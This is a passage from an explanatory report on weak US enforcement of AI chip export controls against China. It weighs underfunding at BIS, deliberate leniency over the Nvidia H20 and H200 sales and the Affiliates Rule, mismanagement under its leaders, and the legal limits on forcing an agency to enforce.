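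Besides a lack of money, the Senate staff blamed BIS for failing to use powers it already had, which was their second main finding. BIS can require chip companies to run compliance programs with specific safeguards, but it has relied on voluntary guidelines. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024 it reviewed the programs of only four semiconductor-related companies. It also admitted that it had never brought a case on the theory that a company was aware of a "high probability" of a violation, even though its rules allow this. In January 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's enforcement chief, said that larger fines were coming, but none had been announced 11 months later.

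BIS said it relied on voluntary compliance because cooperation worked better and let it move faster. It did not say it lacked the money for anything else. The Senate staff suggested making companies pay for independent reviews of their compliance programs, as money-transfer businesses already must under anti-money-laundering law. This would cost BIS fairly little, though its staff would have to write the rule, read the results and act on them. The "high probability" cases are a weaker example of low-cost enforcement, because agents still have to gather evidence of what a company knew.

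Later events are mixed evidence for this view. BIS used the broader definition of knowledge against Cadence in July 2025 and imposed much larger fines that year, before any of the fiscal 2026 money arrived, so it could do both with roughly the staff it already had. But such cases take years to build, and agents must have started much of the work when BIS was telling the Senate it was overstretched.

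BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, up from 185 in 2013, although its licensing division was almost the same size in both years. GAO counts these listings as that division's work. If additions later fell sharply, a lack of staff is unlikely to be the main reason.

Nobody has shown how many people BIS needs. GAO found that BIS had not done a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016, and that its budget requests stopped mentioning that plan after fiscal 2017. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model in 2024 but didn't provide it. BIS's estimate of the extra annual funding it needed rose from about $75 million in 2024 to $112 million in the fiscal 2026 request and $215 million in the fiscal 2027 request. Growing threats might justify the increase, but nobody outside BIS can check without the model. BIS had 52 vacant positions at the end of fiscal 2024, about 9% of the total,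 so part of the shortage was a hiring problem.

### Who chose the shortage

Congress and the White House decide how much money BIS gets, so a shortage that lasts for years is partly a policy choice. Congress granted $44 million of the $112 million increase the Trump administration requested for fiscal 2026. Presidents have also asked for too little. According to GAO, Biden's fiscal 2025 request included $3.5 million to begin modernizing BIS's computers. At the time, BIS officials were telling the Senate staff that the job would cost $25 million a year for four years.

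In March 2025 the White House budget office said it would block about $20 million of BIS's money, more than 10% of the bureau's budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). Less than two months later, the Trump administration requested the largest increase in the bureau's history. The descriptions of the two increases in that request, for enforcement staff and for engineers, don't mention replacing the 2006 software. Kessler didn't mention it in his July 2026 testimony either.

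The administration has also given BIS's licensing division more work. The division investigates whether imports threaten national security, which is the legal basis for many of President Trump's tariffs, and it opened at least a dozen such investigations after January 2025.

Commerce's handling of its existing agents has also drawn criticism. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in The Atlantic, based on five people familiar with the matter, that the department had moved BIS agents onto Lutnick's personal security detail. Two former officials said three or four agents usually served at a time. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*, Commerce confirmed that it had temporarily assigned some agents and said Lutnick was facing "the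 highest level of credible threats in the Department's history". It also said it had increased the number of BIS agents, but gave no figures. Four agents are about 2% of the force, and at 20 cases each they would leave about 80 cases to their colleagues. It is unknown whether any chip investigation lost time as a result.

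## The view that weak enforcement is a policy choice

Even a fully staffed agency enforces only as much as its political leaders want. Many critics of the Trump administration, and some of its defenders, think its leniency over AI chips was deliberate, but they disagree about the reason. Some think it was national policy, with officials trading controls for concessions from Beijing or relaxing them so that the world builds its AI on American chips. Others think it served no declared policy and was a favor to companies, above all Nvidia. The two explanations are easy to confuse because a company that wants to sell more chips will usually argue that the sales are good for the country.

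### Leniency as national policy

China can retaliate against export controls. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and in 2025 it began to restrict their export. *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* report from that July that the administration had told BIS to hold back on tougher controls to protect trade talks and secure a meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reports that a similar pause in February 2026, before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, covered limits on Chinese hardware in American data centers. In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* cited two unnamed people who gave the same reason for a delay in adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List.

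If the goal is to bargain, a control is valuable partly because the United States can lift it. But if it lifts a control in response to a threat to rare earth supplies, Beijing learns that such threats work and may make them again.

Defenders of chip sales also argue that it's better for China to depend on American chips than to develop its own. Huang made this case to Trump before the president allowed sales of the H200. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO reportedly spoke to Trump* quotes Lutnick as saying that Huang and Trump discussed the deal more than a dozen times. Huang mainly argued that Chinese developers who got used to Chinese chips would gain expertise that could eventually threaten the American lead, while those who worked on American systems would stay partly dependent on them.

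Opponents reply that the chips are useful to China now. Twenty security experts and former officials wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 that even the H20 beats the restricted H100 at inference, which means running a finished AI model. Nvidia called the criticism misguided and said the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities. Chinese officials have also pushed companies toward domestic chips whatever Washington allows, which weakens the dependence argument.

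The administration hasn't pursued either goal consistently. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* distinguishes controls meant to contain China from "transactional" ones, and describes the administration as pursuing both at once because the White House and BIS were poorly coordinated. While officials were negotiating over chips, BIS was drafting rules that would have tightened controls on Chinese companies' subsidiaries and on foreign chip factories in China.

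### The H20 and H200 sales

Officials changed their minds about the H20 several times in 2025. In early April, Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, though it was unclear whether he and Trump spoke there. The administration blocked the chip that month anyway, then reversed itself in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the deal let taxpayers benefit from the sales and would help pay down the national debt, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Tech 'Piggybacking' From US, Says Treasury Secretary Bessent*.

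Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that remarks about using the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip" contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony. They wrote that either the chip was dangerous and the administration was letting China have it, or the administration had restricted a major American company just to gain leverage in tariff talks. A defender of the administration could answer that a chip can be risky enough to restrict and still be worth trading for rare earths.

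The H200 was a much bigger step because it was not designed to be weak and was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% cut. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes this as an agreement with Xi. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS attached when it began case-by-case reviews in January 2026. A company could ship to China and Macau at most half as much as it shipped to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

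The government collects its 25% as a tariff. Jacobs explains in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that the duty applies when the chips, which TSMC makes, enter the United States on their way to buyers abroad. A tariff on imports is much easier to defend legally than a direct payment in return for a license, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a license application.

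By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, but the approved total is still nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

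Far fewer chips arrived. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25, which would be about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia can't have booked most of those as sales in that quarter, since $2.4 billion over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments but didn't publicly explain why.

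China's reluctance to let the H200 in casts some doubt on the idea that the United States allowed the sales as a concession to Beijing. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but their government seems to have valued the permission less than Nvidia did. The sales fit the argument about keeping China dependent on American chips better than the one about bargaining, and they also fit the claim that the administration was helping Nvidia.

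### The Affiliates Rule

The clearest case of bargaining involves a rule that did little for Nvidia. Companies on the Entity List can avoid its restrictions by buying through subsidiaries that BIS hasn't listed. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule combines listed parties' stakes, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another.

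The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to expire, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, though it matches the terms of the truce, which runs until the same date. As of early December 2026, the rule remains suspended. BIS has neither repealed nor revised it, and it will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

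The suspension probably had little direct effect on AI chip smuggling. The headquarters rule already covers AI chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the Affiliates Rule matters more for other goods, such as chipmaking tools. It also wouldn't cover a front company in Singapore whose owners on paper have no link to a listed party. The suspension is therefore good evidence that the administration trades controls for concessions, but it does little to explain why so many chips got through.

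### Leniency as a favor to companies

Several Democrats in Congress say the administration was serving private interests. In November 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal accused Lutnick of "putting personal profit above public interest", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Senator Elizabeth Warren had said in 2025 that Trump was "helping a giant corporation make big money", according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, which also reported that the White House said it was committed to American leadership in AI. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said more cautiously that Lutnick's reported stalling raised the question of whether the Commerce Department was acting in Americans' best interests.

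Much of the suspicion concerns Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Howard Lutnick ran until he joined the cabinet and that his sons now run. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the firm's chairman, Brandon Lutnick, that it reportedly held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares when his father was confirmed. Howard Lutnick then moved his ownership stake in the firm to trusts that benefit his adult children. The Democrats asked whether he had compromised national security to make money for his children. According to their letter, the firm gradually cut its Nvidia holding by about 49% between September 2025 and March 2026, while officials were examining Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang.

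Cantor also does business with companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers. It was a sales agent this year for a share offering of up to $1 billion by Bitdeer, a Singaporean firm that is building a data center in Malaysia. Swanson, Krolik and Mozur report in *Nvidia row* that the center plans to supply a Chinese technology company, legally under the rules at the time, and that Lutnick favored a looser version of new controls on such data centers. They also report that these dealings are a tiny part of Cantor's business and that there is no evidence they influenced him. The Commerce Department says he has complied with all his ethics agreements.

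In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official says that staff learned of the decision to allow the H20 and H200 sales from the *New York Times*, and that Trump and Huang had clearly made it between them. Unnamed sources also told CBS News that BIS cut back dozens of investigations after Nvidia executives met with senior officials. According to Gupta's *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick denies blocking Nvidia chip smuggling probes*, Lutnick replied "Fake News!" on X and has agreed to testify in public on December 17. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the Megaspeed investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it.

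Access and a financial interest gave officials an opportunity and a possible motive, but they don't show that officials acted for that reason. A president who talks to a chief executive a dozen times may simply come to agree with him. Some features of the H200 policy also don't fit well with the idea that it was a favor to Nvidia. The policy gave AMD the same permission and capped the volume, and BIS approved only a fraction of the chips that the companies wanted to sell.

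Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips are a better test, because the declared policy is to keep them out of China. When asked on November 29, 2026, Trump said China should not have access to them, according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. So the dependence argument, as the administration has applied it, can't justify ignoring Blackwell smuggling. But Trump has stayed loyal to Huang. A week before that statement, he led a push that restored Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, saying that "we have to protect people that come up with these unbelievable ideas".

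A bargaining motive could still explain leniency toward suspected smugglers, if officials feared that punishing them would upset the truce. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026, and that Lutnick resisted and warned it would "start a trade war with China". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, as the story reported, and did not immediately comment on the rest. If the sources are right, the delay went against the president's decisions, so it's hard to call it national policy. But one of them also said that Lutnick had earlier changed Trump's mind in private, in which case Trump's own policy may have wavered. Lutnick may also have delayed because he sincerely believed that action would start a trade war.

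### Changing a rule and failing to enforce one

Suppose BIS licenses a distributor to sell 1,000 H200 chips to Tencent. The sale is legal, the licensing policy is in the Federal Register, and BIS reports the approval to Congress. Now suppose another distributor ships 1,000 H200s to Tencent without a license, and BIS finds out and does nothing. This second sale is a crime if the distributor knew what it was doing. If BIS's inaction was deliberate, it is forbearance, meaning that officials who are able to enforce the law choose to tolerate violations and can reverse that choice.

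| Decision | Did the government announce it? | Is the resulting sale illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| License for H200 sales | Policy published; approvals reported to Congress | No |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Yes | No, unless another control applies |
| Notice that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | On paper, until BIS rescinded the rule |
| Decision not to list a suspicious company | No | No, unless another control applies |
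| Dropped smuggling investigation | No | Yes, if there was a violation |

Critics who want fewer chips to reach China object to everything in the table, but more agents or a more determined BIS would change only the last row and perhaps the fourth. Bessent, who had defended the government's share of chip revenue a year earlier, also distinguished the rules from their enforcement in November 2026. He opposed a bipartisan bill to tighten chip controls, saying "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Bessent on AI chip curbs*.

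The difference also affects what a later government can do, since it could punish a distributor whom BIS merely left alone but not one who relied on a valid license. Under the five-year limit, prosecutors could charge a June 2025 violation until June 2030, almost a year and a half into the next presidential term.

Licensed sales can make enforcement harder because an investigator who finds an H200 in a Chinese data center now has to determine whether that chip arrived under a license. Before 2026, its presence there was strong evidence of a violation. But legal supply should also lower the price of smuggled H200s and make smuggling them less profitable.

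### What the law allows

American courts rarely force an agency to enforce a law. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for a purpose it had not approved. The agency refused and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. It thought agencies better placed than judges to decide whether a violation occurred, whether the agency would win and whether the case is the best use of its money. It added that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act.

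Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". An order to ignore all chip smuggling might qualify, but a decision to drop one case would not.

Officials have even more discretion over export controls. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and consider comments, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. This allowed BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule without considering the comments it had received. The same section exempts BIS's work under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, which people ordinarily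 use to challenge federal agencies. The abdication exception in *Chaney* interprets those provisions, so a challenger probably couldn't rely on it against BIS. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese company couldn't use those provisions to contest its place on the Entity List. The company could argue only that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal authority, which the court found unlikely to succeed. Constitutional claims also remain possible.

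This discretion covers a trade bargain and a favor to a company almost equally well, since a court that can't review a decision won't usually examine the motive for it. Criminal law treats them differently. An official who takes a bribe to drop a case commits a crime, and the main federal conflict-of-interest statute bars officials from working on particular matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The statute doesn't count the interests of adult children, such as Lutnick's sons. Separate ethics rules on impartiality cover close relatives more broadly, though breaking them isn't a crime in itself. Nobody has charged Lutnick with any offense.

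When leniency breaks no criminal law, the main checks on it are Congress's powers to question officials, withhold money and write mandatory duties into the law. Officials can defend bargaining by citing the Export Control Reform Act, which allows controls that significantly further American foreign policy and under which the government should use controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy.

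### Penalties, budgets and prosecutions

One objection to either account is that the same administration toughened enforcement in other ways. Penalties rose sharply in 2025, the administration asked Congress to more than double BIS's enforcement staff, and prosecutors brought the Super Micro case. An administration that wanted weak enforcement would probably have done the opposite.

People who see the leniency as national policy can answer that the bargain with Beijing covered only some kinds of action. China objects loudly to new rules and additions to the Entity List, but it has less reason to object when the United States fines an American company for old shipments. In February 2026, BIS penalized Applied Materials, and the administration reportedly shelved new measures before the summit with Xi. A larger enforcement staff also helps in a negotiation by making a threat to tighten controls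 more credible.

This view is hard to reconcile with the fiscal 2027 budget request for the 40 new overseas officers, who would mostly do inspections. If the administration had decided to tolerate diversion through Southeast Asia to please Beijing, it would have had little reason to ask for them.

Supporters of the favor account can say that a favor to Nvidia doesn't require leniency toward anyone else. Cadence and Applied Materials sell different products, and in the cases described so far, prosecutors charged people at server makers, distributors and front companies. CBS's unnamed sources also allege that BIS investigators took cases to the FBI because Lutnick and Kessler were blocking them, which Lutnick denies. If so, some of the prosecutions went ahead despite Commerce's leaders. But willful smuggling is a matter for prosecutors, and BIS often works with the FBI, so transferring a case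 doesn't by itself show that anyone blocked it.

The budget requests are harder to explain on this view. Hundreds of new agents would find more leads about Nvidia's customers, so an official who wanted to protect the company would have more cases to stop. He might still ask for the agents if he expected to control which cases went ahead, or if the White House wanted the increase. But supporters of this view can then treat a dropped case as proof of a favor and a successful one as proof that investigators got around the official's protection. Because the view would then fit any overall record, evidence for it has to come from individual cases, including who ordered an investigator to stop and what reason they gave.

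## The view that the agency is badly run

People who hold this view think BIS could have done more with the money, staff and legal powers it had. They say its leaders lost or pushed out many of its experts, sent decisions through one office and kept changing direction. In their account, this weakened enforcement even though no one in power wanted that.

Most of the evidence is about licensing. Exporters complain to trade groups and reporters when a license is late, but people outside BIS rarely find out when an investigation is neglected.

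### Slow licenses in an administration that wanted exports

President Trump wanted to sell more American AI chips abroad. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), his AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. But licensing slowed. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026 carried by Transport Topics, reports that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licenses in the first half of 2025, twice the 38-day average for all BIS licenses in fiscal 2023. It also reports that BIS processed about a quarter fewer licenses in 2025, for goods ranging from firearms to supercomputers.

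The 76-day figure covers many kinds of chips bound for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. That makes the delay hard to explain as policy, since making Canada wait gains the government nothing in bargaining with Beijing. Nvidia had to wait too, although it said on July 14, 2025 that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, and Lutnick confirmed that the sales could go ahead. *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story in Malay Mail, reported that more than two weeks later BIS had issued none, with billions of dollars of orders at stake. This delay may have had a purpose, because Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. BIS approved some H20 licenses later that month.

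The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that licenses took 60 days on average in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. By those figures, 22 of the 24 days added since fiscal 2023 came before Trump returned to office. But the averages leave out applications that are still waiting. An application filed in February 2025 and still pending in December would add nothing to the 2025 figure. One US official told Reuters in August 2025 that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades.

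Exporters describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026 with 31 usable responses, 56% of companies reported average reviews of more than 180 days. CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and about two-thirds of the respondents were in the chip industry, which applies for some of the most sensitive licenses. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) also surveyed companies and found that 30% thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, while 47% thought so of other export control agencies, such as those at the Defense and Energy Departments. Those agencies review many of the same exports, so the sensitivity of the goods probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

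A person familiar with BIS's operations gave Bloomberg two innocent reasons for the drop in processed licenses. Companies filed 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, and the federal government shut down for 43 days that autumn. Together these could account for the entire drop. If BIS had processed nothing during the shutdown, it would have lost 12% of the year, which combined with 15% fewer applications gives a fall of about 25%. But BIS told Congress only that the shutdown "slowed" reviews, so the real effect was probably smaller. The delays may also have caused some of the fall in applications, since several companies told CSIS that they had given up on certain sales.

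The shutdown can't explain the 76-day average, which covers the months before it. A likelier cause is that licensing officers were told, soon after the administration took office, to suspend all license processing. That pause lasted for months, according to a person familiar with it and photos of an officer's written procedures. Kessler reportedly told a staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing, and some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with BIS's operations said that account of the meeting was false.

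### The loss of experts

The staff losses behind some licensing delays could also slow smuggling cases and so let smugglers through. The delays alone don't do this, because a late license keeps the chip out of the buyer's hands. To prove an illegal export, an agent must show that the export needed a license. BIS's licensing division makes that determination, and it employs the engineers who know which chips the rules cover. According to GAO, BIS made 3,411 such determinations in 2023.

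By April 2026 BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, according to government personnel figures cited by Transport Topics. Based on GAO's numbers, 533 people worked there at the end of fiscal 2024, which would leave about 430. The fiscal 2026 budget pays for about 629 positions, so nearly a third were empty. Some were new enforcement jobs that BIS had only begun to fill, and it hoped to have 100 more staff by July. But its budget was growing, so a lack of money doesn't explain why its staff shrank.

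Estimates of how many experts have left vary. Bloomberg found, partly by checking LinkedIn profiles, that nearly a fifth of the licensing division's 218 staff had left. The Wire China reported that by September 2025 at least 30% of the staff who work on export policy and licenses had gone, through resignations and cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled people had left Commerce in 18 months.

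The accounts agree that many senior people left. Ten of the licensing division's twelve top jobs changed hands after the start of 2025, some more than once, and the director responsible for chip licenses was among those who left. Matthew Borman, who had more than 30 years at the department, and Eileen Albanese, who helped write the AI chip rules, left in the administration's first weeks. Enforcement lost experienced people too. Dan Clutch, the acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, retired in the summer of 2025. Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* reports that Kevin Kurland, who had held several senior posts at BIS over 28 years, left that December.

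The White House lost expertise as well. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed his directorate. Under Biden, that office had brought Commerce, Defense, Energy and State together to write the chip controls. One former official told The Wire China that the result was like "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". After the directorate closed, no one at the White House had its job of pressing a slow department to act.

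The person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked. A BIS spokesperson said changes at the bureau's supply-chain office would "strengthen the Office". New leaders are entitled to replace officials who resist them, but BIS had often not filled the jobs of those who left. In November 2026 the second-ranking posts in both the licensing and enforcement divisions were vacant, according to a federal registry that CBS News consulted.

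### Decisions routed through Kessler

In the past, under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual licenses, and the regulations give them a defined role only in appeals. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that he has a computer system for doing so. BIS processes about 120 applications per working day. If Kessler spent five minutes on each, he would need ten hours a day before he looked at any enforcement matter or new rule.

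According to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former employees told NPR he screened all applications because he feared making a wrong decision. The current employee could see "no good pattern" in what he was looking for. Bloomberg's sources said Lutnick also often demanded the final word, even on staff travel. The person familiar with BIS's operations denied this and said tighter control had not caused a backlog.

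Four former Commerce officials described similar problems to CBS News in November 2026. One called the department under Lutnick "very chaotic, very frantic". Another said that Kessler required even the most minor decisions to go through him but didn't want to make any himself, and would ask for a memo with options that he could take to "a decision maker". This fits The Wire China's report that Kessler had limited access to Lutnick. If both accounts are right, staff had to wait for Kessler to get decisions from someone else.

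Commerce didn't respond to CBS News. In August 2025 a BIS spokesperson had told Reuters that Kessler was "restoring integrity" to the bureau and had Lutnick's "full confidence". Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of the BIS under secretary in Trump's first term, called Kessler "a patriot" and praised his decision to replace Biden's planned national caps on chip exports with confidential, case-by-case conditions.

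The Affiliates Rule may be an example of poor decision-making. According to Bloomberg's sources, career staff warned Kessler that it would be hard to implement, and he went ahead anyway. China responded within days with sweeping limits on rare earths, and the administration suspended the rule as part of the truce. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed the sources' account, including the warning.

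Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS survey, blames policy more than Kessler's habits. She told NPR that the administration kept switching between protecting technology and promoting sales, so BIS's leaders were unsure which to pursue.

### Rules that companies found unclear

Complaints about BIS's guidance are older than the current leadership. For its December 2024 review, GAO analyzed 145 public comments on the 2022 and 2023 chip rules and interviewed people from the industry. Some said the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. Others couldn't tell whether an appliance counted as a "computer" or said BIS was slow to answer questions. BIS responded by simplifying a performance calculation, publishing answers to common questions and holding seminars, and some of the people GAO interviewed said it had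 improved.

Contact with companies then shrank. According to Reuters' sources, Kessler urged staff to limit their communications with industry soon after he took office in March 2025, and later asked them to log every meeting in a spreadsheet. In the CSIS survey, 8% of companies called BIS "very responsive" and 38% called it somewhat or very unresponsive. BIS points out that its exporter services office answered 35,516 phone calls and emails in fiscal 2025, 15% more than the year before. Some of these may have come from companies that could no longer get an answer from a licensing officer.

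The AI Diffusion Rule added to the uncertainty because its text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that earlier requirements, including the headquarters rule, still applied.

Misreading the rules can lead to violations. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a rule introduced in 2020. Clearer guidance might also help an honest distributor recognize a front company. But it would do little about the largest alleged smuggling schemes, because people who relabel Nvidia chips as "adapters", as prosecutors allege happened in Operation Gatekeeper, already know they need a license.

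### Whether chip work fared worse than the rest

Bad management should harm most of an agency's work, whether or not it involves chips. BIS's record since 2023 is uneven.

| Task | Earlier figure | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 37,943 (fiscal 2023) | about 30,500 | down 20% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 465 (2023) | 142 | down 69% |
| End-use checks | 1,509 (2023) | 1,840 (fiscal year) | up 22% |
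| Indictments | 112 (2024) | 162 | up 45% |

Licensing and listing fell in the division that lost many of its experts, while inspections and indictments, which fall under enforcement, rose. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, call enforcement "an island of continuity" in a year when much of BIS's other work slowed or paused. Kessler had called for a "massive increase in enforcement" in March 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

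This is a problem for the mismanagement view as an explanation of why BIS failed to catch and punish smugglers. That is mainly the enforcement division's job, and by these measures the division was doing more than before. But the counts cover every kind of export, and many of the indictments probably grew out of investigations that began under Biden, so the counts could rise even if no one worked on new chip cases.

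The collapse in listings is also hard to explain by general disorder. The same division handles licenses and the Entity List, and both had to go through Kessler. Yet in 2025 BIS still processed four-fifths as many licenses as in fiscal 2023, while additions to the list fell by more than two-thirds and then stopped after October 9, 2025. One innocent explanation is that an overloaded official would neglect listings first, because only license applications have a legal deadline and a company that complains.

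Work on China stalled outside chips too. The bureau's supply-chain office, which had barred most Chinese cars from the American market, issued no new rules in the following year on Chinese trucks, routers or telecom companies, although it had made progress on several investigations. *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, describes that inactivity as consistent with a wider pause on punitive steps toward Beijing. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Trump's courtship of Xi, along with advisers who opposed a trade war with China, also slowed the chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026. The delays in these areas do seem to have been deliberate.

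The CSIS survey gives a rough idea of how much of the licensing delay was specific to China. Companies that named China as a primary export market reported a median review time of 210 days, against 135 days for the others. Both medians are well over the 90-day limit, which suggests a general problem, and the 75-day gap suggests an additional problem with China cases. But only seven companies were in the second group, and China cases are often harder to judge. CSIS concluded that the problems "appear primarily administrative".

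Some administrative failings also predate 2025 and have nothing to do with chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to Russia and Belarus for inspection, recorded the results and followed up on violators in fiscal 2022 and 2023. GAO found that BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few reviewers at other departments could open. Officials at those departments sometimes recommended denying a license only because a formal dispute would force BIS to share what it knew. BIS also removed agreed license conditions without asking the other departments, although it said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Commerce accepted all of GAO's recommendations. Bad administration therefore probably explains some of the missed smuggling of 2023 and 2024, alongside the lack of staff.

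### Delay as a means of control

A leader who requires every decision to come to the top can also block things by never acting on them, which leaves no denial for a company to appeal and no order for Congress to ask about. Some of Kessler's practices fit this reading. He reportedly told companies that complained about delays to call him to get a license approved, which made approval depend on access to him. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders.

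The administration describes its control as deliberate and strict. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that BIS was taking a "hands-on approach" and that the days of "rubberstamping" were over. BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, while the Biden administration granted more than 2,100, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. If strictness was the aim, central control worked, and it kept technology out of China.

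However, strictness doesn't explain why a radar for Latin America should wait for months or why a travel request should need the secretary's approval. Disorganization and control can also coexist. A leader who insists on seeing everything will delay many things by accident, and the backlog makes the deliberate delays hard to identify. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Kessler whether he personally reviews license applications and under what circumstances. If his computer system logs the licenses he blocked, those records would show whether the licenses had anything in common.

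## The view that chip controls are hard for any agency to enforce

Some chips would probably reach China even if BIS had plenty of agents, good managers and leaders who wanted the controls enforced. Alan Estevez, who led BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China in 2026 that about 175 agents could not stop a chip that comes from a foreign factory, goes legally to a third country and is then illegally shipped on. He thought three enforcement officers in mainland China and Hong Kong were too few, but said that was not the main problem, because officials have to stop the chips before they get there. Estevez has an interest in this argument, since the chip smuggling began while he ran the agency.

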